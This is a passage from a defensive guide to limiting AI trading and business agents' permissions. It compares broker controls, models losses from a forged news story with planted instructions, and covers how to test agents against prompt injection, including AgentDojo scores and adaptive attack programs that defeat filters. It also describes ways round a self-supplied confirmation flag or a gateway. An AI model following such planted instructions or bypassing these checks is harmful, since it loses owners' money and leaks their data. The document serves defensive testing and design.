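The crypto exchanges Coinbase and Kraken offer agents similar access. The table compares the three companies' controls, based on Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, Coinbase's agent documentation and Kraken's *MCP server*.

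| | Robinhood | Coinbase | Kraken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent can trade | A separate account | Portfolios the customer approves | Wherever its API key allows |
| What it can read | All the customer's accounts | Whatever the customer approves | Balances, orders and trade history |
| Limit on orders | The account's buying power | Per order and per 24 hours, if the customer sets them | Set on the API key, if the customer chooses |
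| Withdrawals | No tool in the published list | No tool, apart from small payments for data | Available if the customer turns them on |
| Confirmation of each trade | On by default for Robinhood's built-in agents | Depends on the AI application | A flag that the agent supplies |

Robinhood's separate account limits how much money a hijacked agent can spend, but not what it can find out. An agent that manages $5,000 can also read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of the customer's other accounts. If the agent also reads news and can open web pages, a planted instruction could make it leak those balances. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping most of their savings at another broker.

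Agents built into Robinhood's app need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise or audit outside agents (*Put institutional power to work*). Customers are notified of every trade (The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*), but the notification can't prevent the trade.

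The range of trades agents can make has also grown. At first, they could only buy stocks and sell the ones they held. Robinhood soon added options, according to The Information, and planned to add crypto. A customer who connected an agent when it could trade only stocks should check what the same connection allows now.

Coinbase has the most detailed limits of the three. Customers can set one limit for each order and another for all orders in the last 24 hours, and Coinbase's servers enforce both, as Bulusu (2026) reported in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* on November 12. The servers refuse any new or edited order that would exceed either limit. Without the check on edits, an agent could place a 50-dollar order and then change it to 5,000 dollars. The agent can always cancel an order, even when it has used up its limit.

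These limits have gaps. Orders have no cap until the customer sets one. Coinbase also exempts trades that close a position, take-profit and stop-loss orders attached to another order, conversions, and transfers between the customer's own portfolios. The exemption for closing trades is sensible, because an agent at its limit may need to get out of a losing position. But a hijacked agent could use it to close every position at a bad time.

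Coinbase recommends creating a separate portfolio for the agent and funding it only with money the customer is willing to lose. However, these separate portfolios support only spot crypto, meaning coins bought outright. Customers can trade US futures only in their default portfolio, so an agent that trades futures needs access to that portfolio.

No Coinbase tool can withdraw cash or crypto, but an agent can pay approved data providers up to 5 USDC (about $5 in digital currency) per request. That cap doesn't limit the daily total, so 100 payments could cost $500 unless another account control stops them. Coinbase notes that the server doesn't enforce a research budget just because it is in the agent's prompt.

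Kraken has the safest defaults. Its MCP server runs on the customer's own computer and offers only market data, read-only account access and simulated trading unless the customer enables more tools when starting it. The additional tool groups include `trade` for real orders and `funding` for withdrawals.

Kraken's check on these dangerous tools is weak. Each call must include `acknowledged: true`, but the agent can add that flag itself. Kraken describes the flag as a confirmation gate that doesn't rely on the agent's judgment alone. It might prevent a few accidental calls, but it won't stop an agent that is following a planted instruction. The flag would represent a person's approval only if the AI application asked the customer before sending the call. Starting the server with `--allow-dangerous` removes the check.

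Hiding the dangerous tools also fails if the agent can run commands on the same computer. The server's tools are commands in Kraken's command-line program, so the agent could place an order by running that program with the stored API key. Limits on the key would still apply. Kraken advises customers to give each key as few permissions as possible, and to use its settings page to limit position sizes and list the currency pairs the key can be used to trade.

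Charles Schwab, which holds $13.33 trillion in client assets, is moving more slowly. According to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), on October 15 the broker outlined a limited pilot that lets traders connect one AI model. Schwab controls the login, bars the model from moving money in client accounts, and blocks unauthorized agents that try to sign in as clients. Such sign-ins are a risk for other brokers' customers too, because an agent with the customer's password could use the ordinary website and avoid the limits on its MCP connection.

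A ban on moving money prevents an agent from transferring the balance to a thief, but the agent can still lose money on bad trades. A thief can profit from those trades by selling the agent a worthless stock at a high price.

### The Market Access Rule

US stockbrokers were checking orders automatically long before customers had AI agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers use their connection. These brokers must have controls designed to block:

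- orders that would take a customer past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
- orders for securities that the broker or customer may not trade.

With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so neither a customer's trading software nor an agent can switch them off.

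The SEC's first case under the rule shows why limits on single orders aren't enough. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found, among other failings, that the firm had no adequate control linking its total orders to a capital limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

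The rule covers an agent's stock orders as it does a person's, but it protects the broker and the market more than the customer. A customer with $5,000 in cash can spend it all on a terrible stock without necessarily exceeding a credit limit. An owner who wants a lower limit has to set one. The rule covers only securities, so it generally doesn't apply to buying bitcoin.

### Loss limits for a 5,000-dollar account

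Suppose the trading agent's owner allows orders of up to 500 dollars each and a total of 1,500 dollars in any 24 hours. The agent reads a forged news story containing an instruction to buy shares in a small company. The story's author already owns shares and sells them as the agent buys, and then the price falls by 40 percent.

*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes schemes in which criminals use stolen logins of brokers' representatives to push up the prices of small stocks and thinly traded options. A planted tip could lead a trading agent to make the same purchases without a stolen login.

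The most the owner can lose on these purchases is:

loss = f × min(n × D, C)

Here f is the fractional fall in price, n is the number of 24-hour periods before someone stops the agent, D is the daily limit and C is the cash available. If someone stops the agent within the first 24 hours, the loss is at most 0.4 × 1,500 = 600 dollars. If the agent could spend the whole balance at once, the maximum loss would be 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000 dollars.

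The 600-dollar figure rests on several assumptions:

- The account starts with 5,000 dollars in cash and no holdings.
- The agent can only buy shares with that cash. It can't borrow, trade options or futures, or sell shares it doesn't own.
- The daily limit counts every purchase at the price actually paid, including shares the agent has since sold.
- Each purchase loses 40 percent of what the agent paid, and there are no fees.

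Even if the stock became worthless, one day's purchases could lose no more than 1,500 dollars. But the limit only slows losses, and if nobody notices the problem, the same 40 percent fall could cost 1,200 dollars after two days, 1,800 after three and the full 2,000 on the fourth. The owner should therefore check the account every day, or at least read the notifications.

The loss can be larger when one of the assumptions fails:

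| What changes | Calculation | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500 × 40% | $600 |
| The daily limit resets at midnight, and the agent buys just before and just after | 3,000 × 40% | $1,200 |
| There is no daily limit, and the agent can borrow another 5,000 dollars | 10,000 × 40% | $4,000 |
| The limit counts only the deposit on a futures position worth ten times as much | 15,000 × 40% | $6,000 |
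| The agent orders 150 shares quoted at $10, pays $12, and the price falls to $6 | 150 × $6 | $900 |
| The limit applies to shares held, and the agent buys and sells ten times, losing 10% each time | 10 × 1,500 × 10% | $1,500 |
| The account also holds 3,500 dollars of funds, which fall by 10% | 600 + 350 | $950 |

**Leverage.** Borrowing lets the agent eventually invest more, but the daily limit still holds the first day's loss to 600 dollars if it counts the full value of each purchase. A futures trader puts down a deposit that may be a small part of the position's value. If the limit counts only the deposit, the loss can exceed everything in the account, although the broker would normally try to close the position before then. Even without borrowing, the agent can lose the whole purchase price of an option, because an option can expire worthless.

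The owner should open a cash account, which doesn't allow borrowing, rather than a margin account, which does. Robinhood may offer a choice between the two. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an early version of its built-in agent, mentions that a tester's agent account could be a margin account. Customers' terms may be different.

A market order buys at the best price available, which may be well above the last quoted price if few people are selling. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so a market order can cost more than the agent's limit. This is most likely with the small, thinly traded stocks that manipulators prefer.

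Ordering by dollar amount fixes the total spent but not the price per share. In the table's example, 1,500 dollars would buy 125 shares at 12 dollars each, and the owner would lose 750 dollars when the price fell to 6. A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay per share. With a limit of 10 dollars, the agent would buy at most 150 shares, and the owner would lose at most 600 dollars. The order might also go unfilled, in which case the owner would lose nothing.

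**Repeated trading.** A limit on how much stock the agent holds doesn't limit how often it trades. The agent can buy 1,500 dollars of a stock, sell at a loss and buy again. A limit on total purchases prevents this, as long as selling shares doesn't restore the amount the agent can buy. In Robinhood's employee test, automations could run as often as every minute. At that rate, an agent placing 500-dollar orders with no daily limit could spend the whole 5,000 dollars in ten minutes.

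**Existing holdings.** A purchase limit can't protect the owner from a fall in what the account already holds. In the table's last row, 350 dollars of the loss has nothing to do with the forged story. An owner who wants to limit the total loss also needs a rule based on the account's value, such as blocking purchases when it falls below 4,500 dollars. Even that can't guarantee a maximum loss, because prices can keep falling after purchases stop.

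A simpler alternative to a daily limit is to put less money in the account. If the owner deposits 1,500 dollars and keeps the other 3,500 elsewhere, the forged story can cost at most 600 dollars, however long the agent runs. This works at any broker that keeps the agent in a separate cash account. But the agent can't manage the rest of the money, so the owner has to add funds by hand as the agent proves reliable.

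### Securities and order types

A list of allowed securities would have blocked the purchase, because the small company's stock isn't one of the 20 funds the owner has chosen. Large, widely traded funds are much harder to manipulate, and a single forged story is unlikely to make one fall by 40 percent. The dollar limits are still useful if the owner adds something risky to the list or the agent makes a mistake with a listed fund.

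The list should use exact symbols and exclude leveraged funds, which can look like ordinary funds but use borrowing or derivatives to double or triple a market's daily movement. These funds create leveraged exposure even in a cash account.

Kraken lets customers put a list of trading pairs on the API key. For a broker without such a setting, the owner can place a gateway between the agent and the broker. The gateway is a small program that holds the broker's token and gives the agent only a few narrow tools, such as `buy_fund`, `sell_fund` and `cancel_order`. For this account, it could enforce the following rules:

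| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Securities | The 20 chosen funds only |
| Purchases | Limit orders, at most 1% above the latest quote |
| Size | 500 dollars per order and 1,500 dollars per 24 hours |
| Sales | Only shares the account holds, at most 1% below the latest quote |
| Expiry | All unfilled orders end when the market closes |
| Cancellation | Always allowed |
| Reading | This account and market prices only |
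| Borrowing, options, futures, transfers | None |

When the agent asks to buy a fund, the gateway does the following:

1. It checks that the owner hasn't stopped trading and that the fund is on the list.
2. It gets the latest price directly from the broker and checks the agent's price against it.
3. It multiplies the number of shares by the highest price the agent is willing to pay. If the result is over 500 dollars, it refuses the order.
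4. It adds up the purchases of the last 24 hours and any open orders, and sets aside the money for the new order if the total stays within 1,500 dollars.
5. It gives the order a unique number and sends it to the broker.
6. If the order expires or the agent cancels it, the gateway releases the money for any shares it didn't buy.

The fourth step has to be an atomic reservation, as for any shared budget. If the broker's reply gets lost, the gateway can look up the order by its number or resend it under the same number, if the broker supports this, instead of buying twice. Under Coinbase's instructions for data payments, an agent that isn't sure whether a payment went through should likewise reuse the original identifier, because a new one could reserve the money again.

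Orders need to expire when the market closes because some would otherwise stay open for weeks. Suppose the agent places $1,500 of orders on each of three days at prices slightly below the market, and none of them fill. A price drop on the fourth day could fill them all at once, along with a new order for the remaining $500. If the limit counts only orders placed in the last 24 hours, the agent would have spent the whole $5,000 in a day without breaking it.

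The rules for sales are looser because selling usually reduces risk. Selling all 5,000 dollars of holdings 1 percent below the quote would cost the owner about 50 dollars, plus any tax and missed gains. That is a reasonable price for letting the agent sell quickly. With thinly traded stocks, the quote may be far from what the owner could otherwise get, so sales would need a limit too.

A stop-loss order, which sells automatically when the price drops to a chosen level, can reduce losses further. If the agent had set one 20 percent below its purchase price, the forged story might have cost 300 dollars instead of 600. But a standard stop-loss becomes a market order when it triggers, so if the stock is collapsing, the shares may sell for less than the chosen price.

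The gateway protects the account only if the agent has no other way to trade, such as the broker's token, a browser signed in to the owner's account, or access to the computer that runs the gateway. A broker's own limits are harder to bypass because they apply to every use of the agent's connection. An owner who can set the 500- and 1,500-dollar limits at the broker should do so and use the gateway for the remaining rules.

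The gateway can't check whether an allowed purchase is a good idea, so orders based on outside news still need the owner's approval. At Robinhood, leaving trade approvals on is enough for a built-in agent.

### Simulated trading first

Before giving the agent real money, the owner can let it paper trade, which means trading with imaginary money at live prices. Kraken's paper-trading tools need no credentials, so the agent can't place a real order with them. Robinhood's `review_equity_order` tool simulates a single order and returns any warnings. If the broker has no simulator, the gateway can record the agent's orders instead of sending them.

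The owner should look mainly at how the agent behaves. Signs of trouble include orders for securities that aren't on the list, repeated orders after a delay, and attempts to get around a refusal. The test should use the same model and application as real trading, because both affect the agent's behavior. When Coinbase tested order placement through its MCP server, Claude's web application showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. The desktop version of Claude refused most of the orders that the web version accepted. Less capable models sometimes chose the wrong product, such as a coin priced in dollars instead of one priced in USDC.

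Simulated profits are much weaker evidence. A few good weeks may come from luck or a rising market, and a simulated order doesn't move the price. A simulation could show the agent buying a small company's stock at the quoted price when a real order would have cost 20 percent more.

When the agent moves from testing to real trading, the owner should issue a new credential and start with limits below the final ones, perhaps $50 per order. If only the prompt had to change, the agent could have placed real orders throughout the test.

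### A stop the agent can't undo

A reliable stop has to work outside the agent, and the agent must have no way of reversing it.

At Coinbase, the owner can set a limit of 0 on the settings page. Coinbase says this pauses all agent orders, but it also exempts closing trades from its limits, so an owner who wants no trading at all should also revoke the agent's connection. Clearing the chat or deleting the agent's instructions doesn't revoke it. The agent can read its limits with the `agent_controls_get` tool but can't change them through its connection. It might be able to change them in a browser signed in to the owner's account, which is another reason not to give a trading agent access to such a browser.

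Stopping the agent may leave its earlier orders in place. Under Robinhood's agreement for employee testers, disabling the agent prevents new instructions but doesn't cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. The owner should follow a fixed order:

1. Block new orders, by setting the limit to 0 or using a switch in the gateway.
2. Cancel the open orders, except any stop-loss orders that still protect a holding.
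3. Revoke the agent's connection or API key.
4. Check the account's history for orders that filled in the meantime.
5. Decide by hand whether to keep or sell what the agent bought.

Blocking new orders before canceling open ones matters because the agent might otherwise replace each order as the owner cancels it. The owner should practice this once during simulated trading and know how to do it from a phone.

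The gateway can also stop trading automatically. For this account, it could block purchases when the account's value falls below 4,500 dollars, when the broker rejects three orders in a row, or when the gateway's record of the holdings doesn't match the broker's. It shouldn't sell everything, since that could turn a brief fall into a permanent loss, and an attacker might be able to trigger it. Only the owner should be able to restart trading, by signing in on a device the agent can't use.

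### What regulators have said

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human review, and how to track the agent's decisions and restrict its actions.

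In January's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, listed the kinds of agents that FINRA's staff had discussed with firms. They include trade execution agents, which develop strategies and place trades with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert notes that the list creates no new requirements and that existing rules still apply. The list describes what firms are exploring, so it isn't evidence of how often agents exceed their authority.

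FINRA's 2027 report, published on December 7, is more specific. According to Almazora, FINRA suggests practices including narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Taken literally, the restriction on system access would rule out a trading agent. But FINRA presents these practices as suggestions for brokerage firms, and it does not specify how they apply to an agent that a customer connects from outside.

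On June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026) and several other House Democrats sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents that trade. They asked whether the SEC has required or recommended approval procedures, transaction logs, restrictions on the customer data a model can read, or limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and whether the SEC has assessed the risk of prompt injection. Their letter raised the possibility that many agents trained on similar data will make the same trades at once, which no limit on a single account would prevent.

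The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. On August 13, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public response. In May, before the letter, Chairman Atkins had pointed to the 1990s, when the SEC gave new electronic trading systems room to develop, first through case-by-case relief and then through more flexible rules (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

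For now, the brokers' terms make customers bear the losses. Robinhood's customers assume all the risk of trades their agents place, and Coinbase's customers are solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing their agents' trades.

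## Testing the permissions and keeping them current

An agent that works properly never tries the actions it should be unable to take, so months of normal use can fail to reveal that its login has far too many permissions. Somebody has to try those actions on purpose before release, and the checks have to continue afterward because tools, staff and tasks change.

### Testing without the model

The first tests should bypass the model. A tester writes each forbidden request by hand and uses the agent's credentials to send it directly to the system that should refuse it. Asking the agent to delete a customer's record is a weaker test, because the model may decline even if its login can delete every record in the database.

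A model's refusals can also disappear without any change to its access. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated tasks with planted instructions. None of the reported attacks succeeded with the default system prompt, but the model was often only putting off financial requests that lacked details. For their main tests, the researchers added a prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification. A company that added a similar line to make its agent ask fewer questions would lose this accidental protection.

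For the three example agents, the list of forbidden requests could begin like this:

| Agent | Forbidden request | Sent with | What should refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting assistant | Open the payroll file | Its file-server token | File server |
| Reporting assistant | Read an American customer's complaints | Its customer-records token | Customer-records server |
| Reporting assistant | Change a customer's address | The login behind `search_complaints` | Database |
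| Coding agent | Contact an unapproved website | A command in the sandbox | Network proxy |
| Coding agent | Push to the main branch | The token behind `submit_repair` | GitHub |
| Trading agent | Buy a stock outside the 20 funds | The gateway's `buy_fund` tool | Gateway |

The tester should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that uses the same credential. If the assistant is refused the payroll file but also can't open the revenue file, which it is allowed to read, the refusal may only mean that its token has expired. The tester should also inspect the system afterwards, because a badly written server can make the forbidden change and then return an error.

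When several layers should block the same action, the tester has to test each one separately. If the checker refuses the address change, the database login behind it remains untested, so the tester also has to send the request directly to the database.

The tests should do little harm if a permission turns out to be too broad. The address-change test can use an invented customer, and the order to buy shares can be priced so far below the market that it is unlikely to fill before the tester cancels it. A script can rerun all the tests whenever somebody changes a rule, a tool or a credential.

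### Running real tasks with planted instructions

The company also needs to run the whole agent on real tasks, in a copy of its systems with invented data, to check whether the agent can still do its work and whether an attacker can cause harm through permitted actions. Direct tests can't show either. Testers plant instructions wherever outsiders can write, such as in a complaint, a bug report or a news story. They count an attack as successful if the system shows that the attacker's goal was achieved, for example that an email was sent, whatever the agent reports.

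Suppose the company tests the assistant on 100 tasks, 40 of which contain a planted instruction. Before the test, somebody lists the permissions each task needs, 400 in total. The system grants 450 permissions, 380 of which are on the list.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Over-grants | 70 of the 450 granted permissions | 15.6% |
| Under-grants | 20 of the 400 needed permissions | 5% |
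| Prompts per task | 30 prompts ÷ 100 tasks | 0.3 |
| Average delay | 3,200 seconds ÷ 100 tasks | 32 seconds |

The 95 percent figure overstates how well the permissions worked. Suppose the model ignored 30 of the planted instructions and tried to follow the other ten. The permissions then blocked eight of those ten attempts, or 80 percent. The lower figure is a better guide to what would happen if the company switched to a model that follows planted instructions more often.

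The 20 missing permissions caused 12 tasks, or 12 percent of the work, to fail or wait, which is above Noyan's 10 percent limit. Seventy unneeded permissions to read a template matter less than one unneeded permission to send email, so the company should count over-grants separately by mark.

The average delay also obscures differences between tasks. Automatic checks added 2 seconds to every task, and each of the 30 prompts added a 100-second wait, so most tasks were delayed by only 2 seconds, while the few with prompts were delayed by at least 102.

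The company has to consider these measures together. It also needs more than 40 attacks for a precise result, because even if none of the 40 had succeeded, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be as high as 7 percent.

### What AgentDojo tests

AgentDojo, the public benchmark that researchers used to test Progent, FIDES and AgenTRIM, works in much the same way. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal. It now has more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

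In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. In the same simulated bank, an attacker tries to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because a good injection might fool the judge too.

The benchmark reports three scores:

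- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for ten recent models with no added defense. They tried seven fixed attacks on 130 pairs. They also developed new attacks on a smaller set of banking pairs, using two automated methods and seven human experts, who worked for a total of 144 hours. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which at least one attack succeeded:

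| Model | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks, banking only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2 | 83.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks almost as safe as the two strongest models on the fixed attacks alone. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the banking pairs may be easier to attack. The right-hand column also shows a worst case, in which the attacker can try every attack discovered against any of the models. A single attempt would succeed less often.

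### Attackers who adapt

A developer can easily build a defense that stops a known set of attacks and little else, as Debenedetti and colleagues warned when they released the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a program that rewrites the attacks. The program starts with known injections, and a language model analyzes why each one succeeded or failed. The model then writes a new injection, which the program tries on the defended agent. After six rounds, the program keeps the best injection. It uses only the success or failure of each attempt, which a real attacker could often find out too.

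PIGuard, a filter that screens tool results for planted instructions, stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent succeeded after the program adapted them. Limits on tool calls held up better, because rewording an instruction doesn't change which calls the rules allow. With Progent, 7.7 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded, and benign utility fell by at most 7 percentage points on any model. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models, a less favorable result than earlier studies reported.

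Vague requests are the hardest to protect. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, an attacker's instruction can pass as another item on the list. With PIGuard in use, adapted attacks succeeded in 54.2 percent of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in 17.3 percent of cases where the request fully specified the task. A company's test should therefore include the vague requests its employees actually make.

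Adapting the attacks doesn't always help. *APEX* (2026), a paper on another defense, reports that the same program improved little on the original attacks when the agent ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company should still try the program, since its code is public and it needs only a few rounds per attack. The company should also save the attacks that work and rerun them before moving to a cheaper model, because NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in a public contest, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

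No AgentDojo score covers the company's own credentials, so even a model with a perfect score needs the direct tests.

### Finding permissions that nobody uses

After release, a usage review compares the permissions an agent has with those it has used, according to its logs, and the owner removes the unused ones. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner also consider making an extra permission permanent if the agent has needed it in most of its recent tasks. Frequent use shows that the work requires a permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

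The review period has to be longer than the gap between jobs. A 60-day review could remove access to the revenue file between two quarterly reports. It is safer to disable an idle permission first and delete it after the next report has run without it.

The comparison also needs enough detail. If the assistant reads ten customers' records through a login that covers 5,000, its permission to read customer records counts as used. Only a record-by-record comparison would show that it never needed the other 4,990.

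Most companies that do such a review can expect to find many unused permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 risk assessments, found that identities, which included people and programs, used 1 percent of the permissions they had been granted. Over 60 percent of all identities had used no permissions in the previous 90 days. Programs used less than 5 percent of theirs.

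Microsoft was selling a product for managing permissions, and the report doesn't explain how it calculated the average. The 1 percent figure is also low partly because cloud services divide access so finely. More than half the identities had every permission available, and even a busy administrator would use only a small share of those tens of thousands of permissions. But the follow-up, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, found a similar result. Only 2 percent of granted permissions were used, and half of all granted permissions were high-risk.

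*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) claims that 99.8 percent of GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test code automatically, are over-privileged. The researchers examined 447,238 workflows but didn't compare each one's permissions with its actions. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, and only 900 of the workflows they examined contained a setting to change this. The researchers also chose repositories where GitHub's automated account had been active, so some of the workflows probably did need write access.

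The 99.8 percent is therefore mainly evidence that people leave defaults alone. They have since begun to set permissions somewhat more often. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin followed 18,938 workflows in popular projects and found that the share with no stated permissions fell from 84.7 percent in December 2022 to 74.9 percent in September 2024. A company that wants narrow permissions should make "no access" the default for every new agent.

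### Tools that change after approval

An MCP server can change a tool's description after the company has approved it. Suppose `notify_manager` gains a free-text argument and a new description with an instruction to include the full report. The assistant could then put customer data in a chat message.

The host can detect changes to a tool's definition with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the tool's name, description, arguments and annotations. It stores the fingerprint at approval and recalculates it each time the server sends its tool list. If the two differ, the host blocks the tool until somebody has read the changes and repeated the direct tests. It should also block any tool that wasn't on the original list.

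A fingerprint of the description can't detect a change in the code if the description stays the same. A company that runs the server itself can guard against this by installing one exact version and reviewing each update. Developers rarely do this with similar software. Koishybayev and colleagues found that only 1 percent of references to other people's workflow plugins named an exact version of the code, and even those plugins could load other components that might change. A company can't hold a remote server at one version, so it has to rely mostly on regular direct tests and narrow credentials.

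### What a log entry must hold

According to Surapani and colleagues, people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably manage all three. A log entry needs the following:

- the person who asked, the agent, and any sub-agents in between, or the job's owner if it runs on a schedule;
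- an identifier for the task, linked to the original request;
- the time, tool, arguments and resource, and whether the action succeeded;
- an identifier for the credential, with its scopes and expiry time, but never the secret itself;
- the rule that allowed or refused the call and the version of the policy, plus the approver's name if a person decided;
- the fingerprint of the tool's description.

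The log should record permission grants as well as calls, so that an investigator can see who gave the agent a permission and when. The agent must not be able to edit or delete entries.

To test the log, an auditor can pick 20 changes from the customer database's own records and trace each one back to a person, a task and a rule. Starting from the agent's log would miss the most serious problem, since a call that bypassed the checker may have left no entry there.

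### A revocation drill

Revoking a credential rarely takes effect everywhere at once. As Parkinson and colleagues note, the change takes time to spread, services may have cached the token, and requests already under way can still finish. A drill measures the real delay:

1. A script uses each of the agent's credentials every few seconds for something harmless, such as reading a test record.
2. Someone on the security team revokes the credentials, following the written instructions, and notes the time.
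3. The script records the last successful request with each credential.
4. The team tries to get new tokens with any refresh tokens and from any running sub-agents.
5. It looks for work that could continue without the agent, such as scheduled jobs and open share orders.

The company should set a target for each credential before the drill. For the example agents, the targets could be:

| Credential | How to cut it off | Target |
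|---|---|---|
| File and customer-records tokens | Disable the assistant's account | 15 minutes |
| Database login | Disable it and close its open connections | 1 minute |
| Chat token held by the broker | Delete it there and revoke it at the chat service | 1 minute |
| GitHub token behind `submit_repair` | Revoke it on GitHub | 1 minute |
| Trading agent's connection | Block new orders, cancel open ones, revoke the connection | 2 minutes |

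The first target is long because a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept the token for its full 15 minutes. The thief who attacked Cloudflare exported its support cases in just over three minutes. If that risk is too high, the servers can check each token with the authorization server before accepting it, which makes every call slightly slower. Shorter token lifetimes would also reduce the risk.

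### Signs that the permissions are failing

Some warning signs appear in the logs and account lists well before an incident:

- **Shared keys.** The account list shows two or more agents using the same key.
- **Old keys.** Microsoft found that over 45 percent of organizations on Amazon's cloud had access keys that nobody had replaced for at least six months.
- **Missing owners.** Nobody will remove an idle permission if the person responsible for it has left the company.
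- **No refusals at all.** The agent may be behaving perfectly, but its calls may also be bypassing the checker. Repeating a few direct tests will settle it.
- **Many refusals, then a broad grant.** An administrator has probably given up on finding the missing permission. The refused calls in the log show exactly which one to add, and the broad grant can then go.
- **Exceptions that never expire.** The system should end each exception on a set date unless its owner renews it with a reason. After a second renewal, the owner should either add the permission to the table or redesign the task so that the agent no longer needs it.
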